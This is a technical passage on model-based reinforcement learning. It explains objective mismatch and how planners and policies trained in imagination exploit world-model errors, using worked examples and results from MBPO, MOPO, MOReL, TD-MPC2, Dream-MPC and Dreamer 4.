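Measuring the gap requires running the policy, whereas model training already computes prediction error. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether lower prediction error means a better policy, using 1,000 models of a cart-pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a running robot. They scored each model by the likelihood it assigned to recorded transitions, where higher means better prediction, and by the reward a planner earned with it. Better prediction tended to go with higher reward on recordings of expert behavior, but had no clear relationship with reward on data spread over the whole range of states and actions.

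They call the cause objective mismatch. Training adjusts the model to predict transitions, but the agent uses the model to obtain reward, and more accurate predictions need not lead to more reward. On the cart-pole task, the reward the agent earned with some models peaked and then declined while those models' error on held-out data was still falling.

Lambert and colleagues used a deliberate attack to show that a model's likelihood can stay high while the planner's reward falls. They took a cart-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions looked similar except around step 25, where a small change in the model altered the outcome. Ordinary training doesn't search for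 such harmful models, so the attack doesn't show that they are common.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that the mismatch works in both directions, since an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. They propose training the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected real return. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey this and other ways to train models that help the agent make better decisions.

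A visible cause of the mismatch in *Pong* is that the ball covers only a few pixels, so a model can lose it and still predict nearly the whole image correctly. Lu and colleagues added a training loss for errors in the region around the ball, then trained new policies on images from the frozen models. The extra loss raised the average real score by 5.8 to 12 points for four of the five models. STORM stayed at −21, because a sharper picture of the ball doesn't help when the model's predictions don't respond to the player's actions.

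## Trained policies and planners under the same model errors

A decision-time planner and an actor trained in imagination both look for actions with a high predicted return, so an error in the model can mislead either. Training an actor adjusts one set of parameters that must work in every state, while a planner adjusts only a short list of actions for the current state.

### How planners search

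PlaNet, the planner that Hafner and colleagues compared with Dreamer, searches by sampling. With the settings listed in *Dream-MPC*, it makes each decision as follows.

1. It encodes the images and actions so far into a latent state.
2. It draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from a normal distribution.
3. It runs each sequence through the world model and adds up the predicted rewards.
4. It keeps the 100 sequences with the highest totals and fits a new normal distribution to them.
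5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, it executes the first action of the resulting plan, receives a new image and starts again.

One decision therefore takes 120,000 model steps. The search needs no derivatives, and rewards beyond the twelfth action count for nothing.

A gradient planner improves one or more initial action sequences by backpropagating the predicted return through the model to the actions. The first Dreamer also backpropagates the predicted return through its model during training, but its gradient continues into the actor's parameters. In the earlier example with two equal pushes, the first push contributed 1.31 to the gradient for θ and the second 0.90. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent on θ raises both pushes from 1 to 1.221. A planner updates each push separately, raising the first to 1.131 and the second to 1.09.

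TD-MPC2 combines a planner with a policy network and a critic. It looks only three steps ahead and scores each sequence by

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, a₃)

where the policy network chooses a₃. Of the 512 sequences in each round, 24 come from the policy network and the rest from a normal distribution that starts at the previous step's solution, shifted by one action. TD-MPC2 then averages the best 64, giving more weight to higher predicted returns, and repeats this about six times. The policy network itself learns without any search, by following the slope of Q as in SAC.

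*Dream-MPC* replaces the sampling in this scheme with gradients. It takes five sequences from the policy network, improves each with a single gradient step, and executes the first action of the best one. That needs 15 model steps per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2.

### One state or an average over many

In the one-step task from earlier, the true reward rises until the push reaches 1 and then falls, but a faulty model predicts that it keeps rising until the push reaches its cap of 3. Suppose the task has ten equally common states, all with the same true reward, and the model is faulty in only some of them.

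A planner optimizes its push for each state separately. It pushes with 3 in the faulty states, where it actually earns −3, and with 1 in the others, where it earns 1. The actor in this example is too simple to vary its push by state, so training maximizes its average predicted reward over all ten states.

If the model is wrong in one state, raising the push beyond 1 gains 1 per unit in that state but loses 2 per unit in each of the other nine. The average falls by 1.7 per unit, so the actor keeps its push at 1. If the model is wrong in nine states, the average rises by 0.7 per unit, so the actor raises its push to 3 in every state.

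| States where the model is wrong | Actor's push | Actor's real average reward | Planner's real average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −1.4 |
| 7 | 3 | −3 | −1.8 |
| 9 | 3 | −3 | −2.6 |
| 10 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

The shared push protects the actor completely when up to six states are faulty. With seven or more, it makes the actor do worse, because the actor then pushes too hard even where the model is right.

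Both effects occur because the network is limited, not because it was trained in advance. A network flexible enough to learn a separate push for each state would match the planner in every row. Real actors lie in between, since they tend to choose similar actions in similar states. An error in a few isolated states may therefore average out, but an error across a region of similar states probably won't.

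*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) provides some evidence that optimizing harder for each state increases exploitation. Its policy network refines an action over several rounds for the current state instead of outputting it in one pass, which places it between an ordinary actor and a planner. With the default settings, this network led to more overestimation of values than an ordinary policy network did, and the policy changed faster during training.

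*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) explains that a better optimizer can exploit optimistic errors in the critic and end up with a worse policy on the real system, because the critic's estimates feed into its own training targets. The tutorial adds that ordinary policies have the same problem if they optimize the critic's estimates too hard early in training. However, this evidence concerns errors in the critic, and each agent trained its own, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of policy would respond to the same fixed error.

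### Freedom to choose odd actions

A planner choosing 12 steps for a robot with six motors can set 72 numbers independently, while an actor's actions all have to come from one network that maps states to actions. The recorded data also come largely from earlier versions of the actor, so the model is often more accurate near the actor's usual behavior than near an arbitrary sequence of actions.

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) show how this freedom can lead to a bad plan. They trained a recurrent model of a simulated chemical reactor on recordings of a conventional controller, then used gradients to plan how to raise the production rate from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The plan moved the valves abruptly. The model predicted a good outcome, but in the simulated reactor the pressure exceeded its 300 kPa limit.

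They then compared planners on two standard control tasks, giving every planner the same learned model for each task and plotting predicted rewards against real ones. On the cart-pole, which has a single action, the model was already good after a few episodes and no planner exploited it. On the half-cheetah, a gradient planner using the Adam optimizer exploited the model easily, and the cross-entropy method exploited it less. A penalty on unfamiliar trajectories reduced the exploitation for both.

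In a longer test, Boney and colleagues ran the planners on three half-cheetah models, for five episodes each, replanning at every step. Without the penalty, the cross-entropy method averaged 10,955, while Adam failed completely on the same models because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. With the penalty, the cross-entropy method averaged 12,967 and Adam averaged 12,796.

The comparison may be biased toward the cross-entropy method, because that method also chose the actions while the three models were learning. Their training data therefore already contained the results of its mistakes. The models had no such training on the situations that Adam's plans led to. Both methods are also planners, so the experiment doesn't show how a trained actor would compare with them.

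More recent world models have the same weakness. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) notes that these models usually learn from a fixed set of expert trajectories, while a gradient planner chooses actions only to optimize the planning objective. The planner therefore moves into parts of the latent space that the training data rarely or never covered, where even small errors grow as the rollout continues.

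*Dream-MPC* tested how much a planner depends on starting near a trained policy's actions. On the task of making a simulated humanoid run, the policy alone scored 458, and gradient planning that started from its actions scored 531. When the planner started from random sequences, the score fell to 7, although it now had 512 candidates and five gradient steps for each. The search may have found plans that scored well in the model but failed in the actual environment, or it may have got stuck and found nothing good even in the model. The predicted returns would distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't report them for this test.

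### What replanning corrects

A plan goes out of date when the real state departs from the predicted one. Suppose a pole's lean really follows

s′ = 1.2s + 0.5a

but the model overestimates the effect of the push and predicts 1.2s + 0.6a. From a lean of 1, the planner chooses a push of −2, which would bring the lean to exactly 0 in the model. In reality it brings the lean to 0.2. If the agent kept to its original plan, the next push would be 0 and the lean would start growing again by 20% per step. If it observes the 0.2 and replans, it pushes with −0.4 and reduces the lean to 0.04.

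A trained policy makes the same correction. The best policy in this faulty model is a = −2s, which also pushes with −2 and then with −0.4. Replanning has an advantage over fixed action sequences, but in this example it has none over a policy, because a policy also reads the real state at every step. Replanning also does not help when the model makes the same mistake again. In a faulty state of the ten-state task, the planner pushes with 3 on every visit.

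A planner can do better than the actor in states that were rare in the actor's training. The actor's output there is generalized from other states, while the planner runs a new search from the current state. The model may also be inaccurate in these states, so the benefit depends on whether the model or the actor generalizes better.

*Dream-MPC* provides indirect evidence that planning reduces the effect of errors. Fully trained agents had to make a simulated dog run, choosing actions with either the policy network alone or one of two planners. In all three cases, episodes with larger errors in the critic's estimates tended to have lower returns, with rank correlations of −0.74 for the policy alone, −0.66 for the sampling planner and −0.59 for the gradient planner. The paper suggests that replanning compensates for some errors, and that the gradient planner is the least affected because it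 stays closer to the policy's actions. But the correlations don't show that the errors caused the low returns, since both could result from the dog getting into an unfamiliar position.

Replanning can also increase exploitation of model errors. Many planners save computation by starting each search from the previous solution. Boney and colleagues point out that the optimizer then keeps working on essentially the same plan from one step to the next, so each action receives more rounds of optimization than the settings suggest. If the plan relies on a model error, each new search starts from that flawed plan.

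### How long a mistake lasts

A planner without a critic stores almost nothing between decisions, so if new data correct the model in a faulty state of the ten-state task, the planner pushes with 1 on its next visit. An actor that has learned to push with 3 there needs further training to change. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a corrected reward slope of −2, each update lowers the push by 0.02, so returning to 1 takes 100 updates.

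Storing behavior can also help. An actor that has learned a good action keeps it for a while even if the model later gets worse, whereas a planner is only as good as its current model. The *Pong* agents that Lu and colleagues froze may be an example, since their policies played well even though a new policy couldn't be trained in their final models.

In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) trained neural-network agents on one set of grid mazes and then switched to another. Agents that updated their stored values with experience simulated by a model adapted more slowly than agents that used a model to search before each action. Alver and Precup had predicted this, because a model that has learned the old mazes keeps generating experience that resembles them until it has learned the new ones. The searching agents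 also had stored values but updated them only with real experience, so their advantage may come from the data used to update those values as much as from the search.

A critic makes a planner's mistakes last longer, and they may last even longer in hybrids such as TD-MPC2. In these hybrids, the critic learns to predict the return of the policy network, as in DDPG, but the planner chooses the actions the agent takes. When the policy network outputs an action that the planner would never choose, the data contain no example of that action's outcome to correct the critic's estimate.

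*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a world of six states, two of them final. The critic overestimates the worse final state. Starting on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead chooses the better final state and earns 10 every time. It never visits the worse one, so the critic's error remains. When the agent later starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse final state. A policy that followed the critic alone would have gone to the overestimated state at once and revealed the error.

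Lin and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average discounted return of its policy network over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a standing hopper with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, they were 746% too high on a sliding task and 2,159% too high on a running task. The largest percentages are partly due to the policy network's low returns. In *Dream-MPC*'s tests, the network scored only 8 on the running task without the planner, so even a modest overestimate would be a large percentage.

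Lin and colleagues then added a term to the policy's loss that keeps it close to the actions the planner has taken. This reduced the overestimation and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid tasks. Simply copying the planner's actions worked nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it. The result supports their explanation, but the change also gives the planner a better policy to start from, which alone could raise the score. The explanation also doesn't account for the underestimate that *Dream-MPC* found late in training on the running dog task.

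According to *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), a weak policy network misleads the planner's search, because the value at the end of each plan is the value of continuing with that policy. The policy network was weaker than the planner in difficult environments but not on an easier task, making a two-legged walker run. The paper's agent, BMPC, trains its policy network to imitate the planner.

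Looking ahead reduces the harm from a wrong critic only partly. Suppose the critic's estimates are all within ξ of the best achievable values, and the model and the search are perfect. By the bounds that Lin and colleagues use, an agent that looks one step ahead can lose up to

2γξ / (1 − γ)

and an agent that plans H steps can lose up to

2γᴴξ / (1 − γᴴ)

With γ = 0.99, that is 198ξ for one planned step and 65ξ for three. Errors in the dynamics model add a separate term. If the critic's values can be as high as R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward, this term has the same form as Chen and colleagues' bound for a policy, regardless of the number of planned steps. It uses the model's largest error instead of the average. These worst-case results therefore give no reason to expect a planner to be safer than a trained policy when the dynamics are wrong.

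### Comparisons of complete agents

The best-known comparison between a trained policy and a planner is Dreamer's average score of 823 against PlaNet's 332. But PlaNet has no critic, and Dreamer was also shortsighted without one, so the missing critic explains much of PlaNet's low score even if its planner didn't exploit model errors. Each agent also collected its own data, so their models differed, and the Dreamer paper doesn't compare their predicted returns with real ones.

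Dreamer and PlaNet also used different amounts of computation. Dreamer trains on 3.75 million imagined steps per episode, in 100 updates of 37,500 steps each. PlaNet's search takes 60 million imagined steps over the 500 decisions in an episode. Hafner and colleagues report that training took 3 hours per million environment steps for Dreamer and 11 for PlaNet.

*Dream and Search to Control* (Koul, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) added a planner to Dreamer. The actor still learned in imagination, but the agent used search to choose its actions while collecting data. In the simpler version, the agent considered 150 possible first actions, 100 from the actor and 50 at random, imagined following the actor for ten steps after each, and took the one with the highest lambda-return. The other version used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and explores the promising branches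 more.

Across 20 control tasks with three runs each, both versions generally learned from less data than plain Dreamer, and the simple search usually did as well as the much slower tree search. On the hopper tasks, both began slightly behind Dreamer and overtook it later. Koul and colleagues suggest that early errors in the reward and value estimates accumulated during the search and led it away from good actions. If so, the planner did worse than the actor because of errors in the same agent's models, but they didn't measure those errors.

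MuZero, an agent that plays board and video games, also uses tree search, and trains its policy network to reproduce the search results. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) disabled search in different parts of the agent and tested it on eight tasks, from Go to a simulated humanoid. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. A version that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute training targets, had a median score of 46.7. Searching deeper to compute the targets raised the median to 68.5, and instead adding search only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7.

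Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning is most useful for learning, and less so for acting after training. They also found that planning could make up for small differences between training and test situations if the model was good enough, but didn't produce strong generalization by itself. A policy that learns to copy a search can also copy its mistakes, so MuZero's policy and planner aren't independent ways of using the model. The study measured rewards but didn't measure how much the policy or planner exploited model errors.

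### Giving both methods the same model

Alver and Precup came closer to a controlled test by giving both methods the same faulty models. They wrote ten models of a small grid world by hand. The first put the goal where it led to the worst possible behavior, and the others moved it step by step to its true position. A planner used each model to improve a fixed starting policy by one step. The other method, a version of Dyna, used the model to update stored values until they stopped changing. The planner did better in the real grid when the model ranked the two resulting policies in the wrong order, and Dyna did better when the model ranked them correctly.

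This follows almost directly from the design. Dyna optimized fully, so its policy always scored at least as well in the model as the planner's. If the model ranks the two policies wrongly, Dyna's must be the worse one in reality. The experiment shows that optimizing less can protect an agent from a bad model, but not that planning at decision time does. A planner that searched exhaustively in every state would find a policy that scored as well in the model as Dyna's, and would lose its advantage.

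*Dream-MPC* offers the most direct comparison on harder tasks. For each trained agent, it kept the world model and critic fixed and changed only how the agent chose its actions. The table gives averages over eight tasks from each benchmark, with three training runs per task and ten test episodes per run. Meta-World scores are success rates.

| Agent and benchmark | Policy network alone | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
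|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 367 | 657 | 433 |
| TD-MPC2, HumanoidBench | 224 | 761 | 379 |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BMPC, DeepMind Control | 706 | 711 | 725 |
| BMPC, HumanoidBench | 428 | 769 | 874 |
| BMPC, Meta-World | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

One reaching task dominates the HumanoidBench averages, but the order of the three methods stays the same without it.

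For TD-MPC2, both planners beat the policy network on every benchmark, so any harm from exploiting model errors was smaller than the gain from searching. But much of the difference comes from how the policy network learned. BMPC's network, which imitates the planner, does about as well alone as with the sampling planner on DeepMind Control. On the walking humanoid, TD-MPC2's network scored 142 alone and 899 with the planner, while BMPC's scored 930 alone and 917 with the planner.

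On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, BMPC's sampling planner did worse than the policy network it started from. This would be expected if the planner exploited errors in the predicted return, since it changes the policy's actions only to raise that return, but there are too few results to be sure. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of one third, so each training run apparently either always succeeded or always failed. The policy succeeded in 20 of 24 runs and the planner in 14.

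*Dream-MPC* also varied its gradient planner's horizon and number of gradient steps. Increasing either didn't always help, and in some environments it lowered the score. The paper suggests that the model may be inaccurate, especially over horizons longer than those it trained on. If searching harder in the same model lowers real returns, that is closer to evidence that the planner exploits model errors than a difference between two agents is, but demonstrating exploitation would also require the predicted returns.

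Dreamer's actor learns by maximizing the return of long imagined rollouts, whereas TD-MPC2's policy network learns from the critic's slope and BMPC's learns by imitation. The models and critics in TD-MPC2 and BMPC also learned from data that the sampling planner collected, so they should be most accurate for that planner's behavior.

| Comparison | World model | Training data | Predicted and real returns |
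|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner and colleagues: Dreamer and PlaNet | same type, trained separately | different | not compared |
| Koul and colleagues: Dreamer with and without search | same type, trained separately | different | not compared |
| Hamrick and colleagues: versions of MuZero | same type | different, except when only test-time search changes | not compared |
| Alver and Precup: handmade models | identical | none needed | model's ranking known from the design |
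| Boney and colleagues: several planners, no trained policy | identical | identical | compared for single plans |
| *Dream-MPC*: policy network and two planners | identical | identical | not compared for all three methods |

None of these comparisons matches the amount of computation or separates exploitation by an actor trained in imagination from exploitation by a planner. To do both, researchers could freeze a world model and critic trained on data from a third policy. They would train an actor inside them until its imagined return stopped rising, and give a planner the same critic and the same number of steps. They would then start both from the same real states and record their imagined and realized returns at several levels of computation. Lu and colleagues did part of this when they trained new actors inside frozen *Pong* models, but they measured only the real scores and did not test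 a planner.

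## What limits exploitation: new data, short rollouts, pessimism and behavior priors

Whether an agent searches or follows a trained policy, it can exploit a model error only if that error is still in the model and raises the agent's imagined return. New data can remove such errors. Short rollouts, uncertainty penalties and behavior priors leave them in the model but reduce how much the actor gains from exploiting them.

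### Correction by new data

In the one-step task from earlier, the actor chose a push of 3 because the model had no data on pushes above 1. When the agent makes this push in the environment, it receives a reward of −3 instead of the predicted 3. This single data point is enough to correct the model if the refitted model draws straight lines between its data points. It then predicts that the reward falls from 1 at a push of 1 to −3 at a push of 3, which matches the true curve, and the actor returns to a push of 1.

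*Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) describes the exploitation of model errors as self-correcting when the agent can keep acting in the real environment. The policy tends to visit states where the model is too optimistic, and the data from those visits correct the model. With a fixed dataset, the errors remain because the agent can't collect new data.

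However, the agent has to make the mistake before it can learn from it. That is harmless in a video game, but one bad decision by a driving policy can cause a crash.

Correction can also be slow. Suppose the dataset holds a million steps, ten of them reveal the model's error, and the model trains on random batches of 2,500 steps, the size the first Dreamer used. About one batch in 40 will include one of those ten. Until the model has learned from them, the actor keeps training on the false prediction.

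New data also corrects only the errors that lead the actor to try an action, not those that lead it to avoid a good one, such as the missed shortcut in Sutton's maze. Sutton's bonus for untried actions and Schmidhuber's random outputs both get the actor to try actions it would otherwise avoid, but it loses some reward when those actions really are worse.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO picks real states from the dataset, runs the current policy for k steps from each in the learned model, and trains a SAC agent on the results. Some earlier agents started their rollouts at the beginning of an episode, so they needed 1,000-step rollouts to cover a 1,000-step task. MBPO can cover the same task with many rollouts of a few steps each.

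The best value of k depends on two errors. The starting states come from older policies, so they differ from the states the current policy would reach. Longer rollouts reduce this mismatch, but they also accumulate model error. Janner and colleagues bound how far the real return can fall below the return estimated from such rollouts. Their bound simplifies to

2R · [γᵏ · ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k · ε_m / (1 − γ)]

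Here R is the largest reward, ε_π is the largest difference between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error on the current policy's behavior. One more step lowers the first term by γᵏ · ε_π / (1 − γ) and raises the second by ε_m / (1 − γ), so it helps as long as γᵏ · ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is 69 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π, and 11 steps if it is 90% of ε_π. If ε_m is as large as ε_π, there is no benefit to imagining any steps.

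The agent can't compute ε_m in advance, because it can measure the model's error only on data from earlier policies. Without an assumption about how well the model generalizes, the bound has to add 2ε_π to the measured error, which makes the best rollout length always zero. Janner and colleagues therefore trained models on data from one policy and tested them on data from increasingly different policies. The error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly for models with more training data. The theorem alone doesn't justify using the model, so the case for using it depends on these measurements.

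On a simulated ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On the hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and with 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

Janner and colleagues also compared a trained hopper policy's returns in the model and in the environment, and found them highly correlated. Across all their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough. But MBPO also kept collecting new data, and it trained several models and picked one at random for each imagined step, so the policy could exploit an error in a single model only some of the time. The comparison doesn't separate the effects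 of these safeguards from the effect of short rollouts.

Short rollouts are now standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the method with roughly 5 to 20 imagined transitions for every real one in the policy's updates. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed rollout length with one that depends on where the model is certain. Short rollouts rely more on the critic, which can lead to edge-of-reach errors.

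### Penalties for uncertainty

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test its model's predictions, so many offline methods make it pessimistic about unfamiliar situations. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a threshold instead. If u is above it, the imagined rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step.

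The one-step task shows how MOPO and MOReL differ. For a push of strength a, u is 0 when a is at most 1, where the model has data, and a − 1 when a is greater. The table uses λ = 2 for MOPO, and a threshold of 0.5 and κ = 3 for MOReL.

| Push | Predicted reward | Real reward | MOPO's reward | MOReL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
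| 3 | 3 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

MOPO's actor stops at a push of 1, the best real choice. MOReL's actor stops at 1.5, the hardest push below the threshold, and earns 0. A lower threshold would fix this. MOPO depends just as much on λ. With λ = 0.5, each extra unit of push would still raise the penalized reward by 0.5, and the actor would go all the way to 3.

If the real reward had kept rising beyond a push of 1, as the model predicted, the recorded data would be identical, so MOPO's actor would still stop at 1 and miss a reward of 3. No setting of λ avoids both mistakes, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

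In longer tasks, MOPO penalizes only the uncertain steps, so a policy can cross a short uncertain stretch to reach a large reward. In MOReL, a single step with uncertainty above the threshold sends the policy to HALT, where it can earn no further reward. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, staying there gives a discounted return of −100.

Yu and colleagues prove that if λ · u is always large enough to offset the effect of the model's error, the penalized return never exceeds the real return. The actor then maximizes a lower bound on the real return, and its policy should do at least about as well as the one that recorded the data. But with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theoretical penalty for an error of only 0.01 in the transition probabilities is 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune.

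They also have no exact u. MOPO trains several networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation, and uses the largest predicted standard deviation instead. This penalizes real randomness too, so a coin toss counts as uncertain even if the model has learned its odds perfectly. MOReL uses the largest disagreement between four networks' mean predictions, which would be zero for that coin toss. However, disagreement misses errors that all the networks share, as in the earlier straight-line example.

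MOPO beat unpenalized MBPO on 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and running. The gain was largest for the half-cheetah with data from medium and expert policies, where MOPO scored 63 and MBPO scored 10 (100 is expert performance). The exception was the hopper with the same kind of data, where MOPO scored 24 and MBPO scored 56.

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with an agent that trained in the same kind of model without HALT. The agent without HALT improved at first, but on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker its real return could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. MOReL's real return rose almost steadily, and its imagined return never went far above it. This comparison is better evidence about exploitation than a final score because it tracks both returns during training.

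### A driving policy with and without an uncertainty cost

Henaff and colleagues tested a penalty on an actor that learned by backpropagation through the model, as in the first Dreamer. Their data were about 5,600 car trajectories from 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings of a highway. A network learned to predict a car's surroundings, position and velocity from its past states, acceleration and steering. They then froze this model and trained the actor on imagined drives, with a cost for getting close to other cars or overlapping lane markings.

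One version of the policy minimized only this cost. Another also minimized an uncertainty cost, which measured how much the model's predictions varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. The uncertainty cost is differentiable, so training can use its gradient to adjust the policy's actions to return to situations the model predicts consistently.

| | Without uncertainty cost | With uncertainty cost |
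|---|---|---|
| Predicted driving cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Model uncertainty | 1,081 | 0.4 |
| Average distance driven | 14.9 m | 168.8 m |
| Drives completed | 0% | 73.5% |

The policy trained without the penalty looked more than twice as good in the model as the one trained with it, but it never completed a drive in the test environment. A car that kept its speed and direction completed 16% of drives. Because the model and training data were fixed, the comparison shows both the exploitation and the effect of the penalty more directly than most. The other cars in the test environment followed recorded traffic and didn't react to the controlled car, which probably made some collisions harder to avoid.

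Longer rollouts greatly improved the penalized policy, whereas MBPO did best with short ones. One likely reason is that the penalized policy had no critic, so it could learn about a later collision, or about drifting away from the data, only if the rollout was long enough to include it.

### Where pessimistic methods stand

Later agents have refined the penalty. On the same 12 walking and running tasks, a comparison in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* gives MOPO an average of 70.3 and VIPO, a pessimistic agent from 2025, the best average of 83.6. (Kidambi and colleagues' table gives MOPO only 36.6, so scores from different years are not comparable.)

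The paper's own agent, NEUBAY, scores 80.1 without any penalty. It trains 100 models and uses a single one throughout each imagined rollout. Its policy has a memory, so during a real episode it can work out which model fits best. To see the advantage, suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, but the recordings contain only the first, which gives a reward half the time. A strongly penalized agent always pulls that lever. An agent like NEUBAY briefly tries the second and keeps whichever gives more reward, so it loses a little if the second lever is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

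NEUBAY still limits exploitation by ending a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. This typically allows rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Ending rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement, reduced the average score from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critic greatly overestimated returns.

Adding a small penalty back to NEUBAY made little difference on average, and a large one lowered the score to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. NEUBAY did best on poor or fairly varied data and was weaker on narrow recordings of competent behavior, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. A good average score therefore no longer requires pessimism, but pessimism is still useful when the data cover a narrow range of behavior.

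The researchers chose NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. They note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare it with. An operator who can't safely test a policy on a real machine can't choose λ this way.

Researchers have nevertheless applied these ideas to physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a REINFORCE-style method that limits how far each update changes the policy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still lists uncertainty calibration, or how well a model's estimated uncertainty matches its actual errors, as an open problem.

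### Dreamer 4 and the human prior

A behavior prior keeps the actor's actions close to those in the recordings, without requiring an estimate of the model's error. Dreamer 4 uses one in learning to play *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It chooses mouse and keyboard actions from screen images. Its hardest goal is to find a diamond, which requires making a series of tools first and takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

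The policy first learns to imitate the players, while a reward model learns to recognize completed tasks. Hafner and colleagues then improve the policy inside the frozen world model with PMPO, whose last term penalizes departures from a frozen copy of the imitating policy. This penalty is

0.3 · average of log(policy's probability / copy's probability)

with the average taken over the policy's own choices. Suppose there are two actions and the policy now picks each half the time. If the copy chose the first action 40% of the time, the penalty is 0.006. If the copy chose it 0.1% of the time, the penalty is 0.83. Dropping a common human action is cheaper: always choosing one of two actions that the copy picked equally often costs 0.21. The policy can therefore become more selective at little cost, but it pays heavily for actions that people almost never take.

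Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games of 60 minutes. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent obtained each item.

| Item | Imitation only | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Furnace | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Training in imagination helped most with the later items. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful games from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Both policies started from the same world model, so the gains come from the last stage of training.

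The results don't show how much the penalty contributed, because none of the comparisons or ablations removes it or changes its weight. The agent comparisons vary whether the policy trains in imagination and what its network learned beforehand, while the other ablations change the design of the world model. Hafner and colleagues say that the balance between the terms of the objective is robust, but give no scores for other settings. They also report success only in the real game, so the gap between imagined and real success is unknown. On the project page, they say that the reward model accurately identifies success in imagined scenes, but again give no figures. Training the same policy with weights of 0 and 0.3, and measuring its success both in imagination and in the real game, would show how much the penalty contributes.

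Dreamer 4 also guards against exploitation by restricting the data that trains its world model's predictions. While the policy learns to imitate the players, half of the training sequences are recordings in which a player completes one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues exclude these sequences from the world model's prediction loss to keep the model from generating overly optimistic futures. A model that saw successes too often might predict them even after poor actions.

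A behavior prior can hold an agent back when the recordings show the wrong behavior. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. MOPO scored 4,017, more than twice the score of the best recorded episode. Two versions of BRAC, an agent without a world model that penalizes departures from the recorded policy, scored 1,070 and 871. BRAC did better on recordings of a walker from one medium policy, where its better version scored 81 and MOPO scored 18. BRAC and MOPO differ in more than their penalties, but the results are consistent with how those penalties work. MOPO's uncertainty penalty allows a new action where the model seems reliable, while a behavior prior discourages the action even if the model is right.

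The prior also protects only indirectly against model errors. The penalty compares the actor's actions with the prior's in each state but doesn't measure whether the state is familiar. Over thousands of actions, small departures that each incur little penalty can lead to situations that no player recorded.

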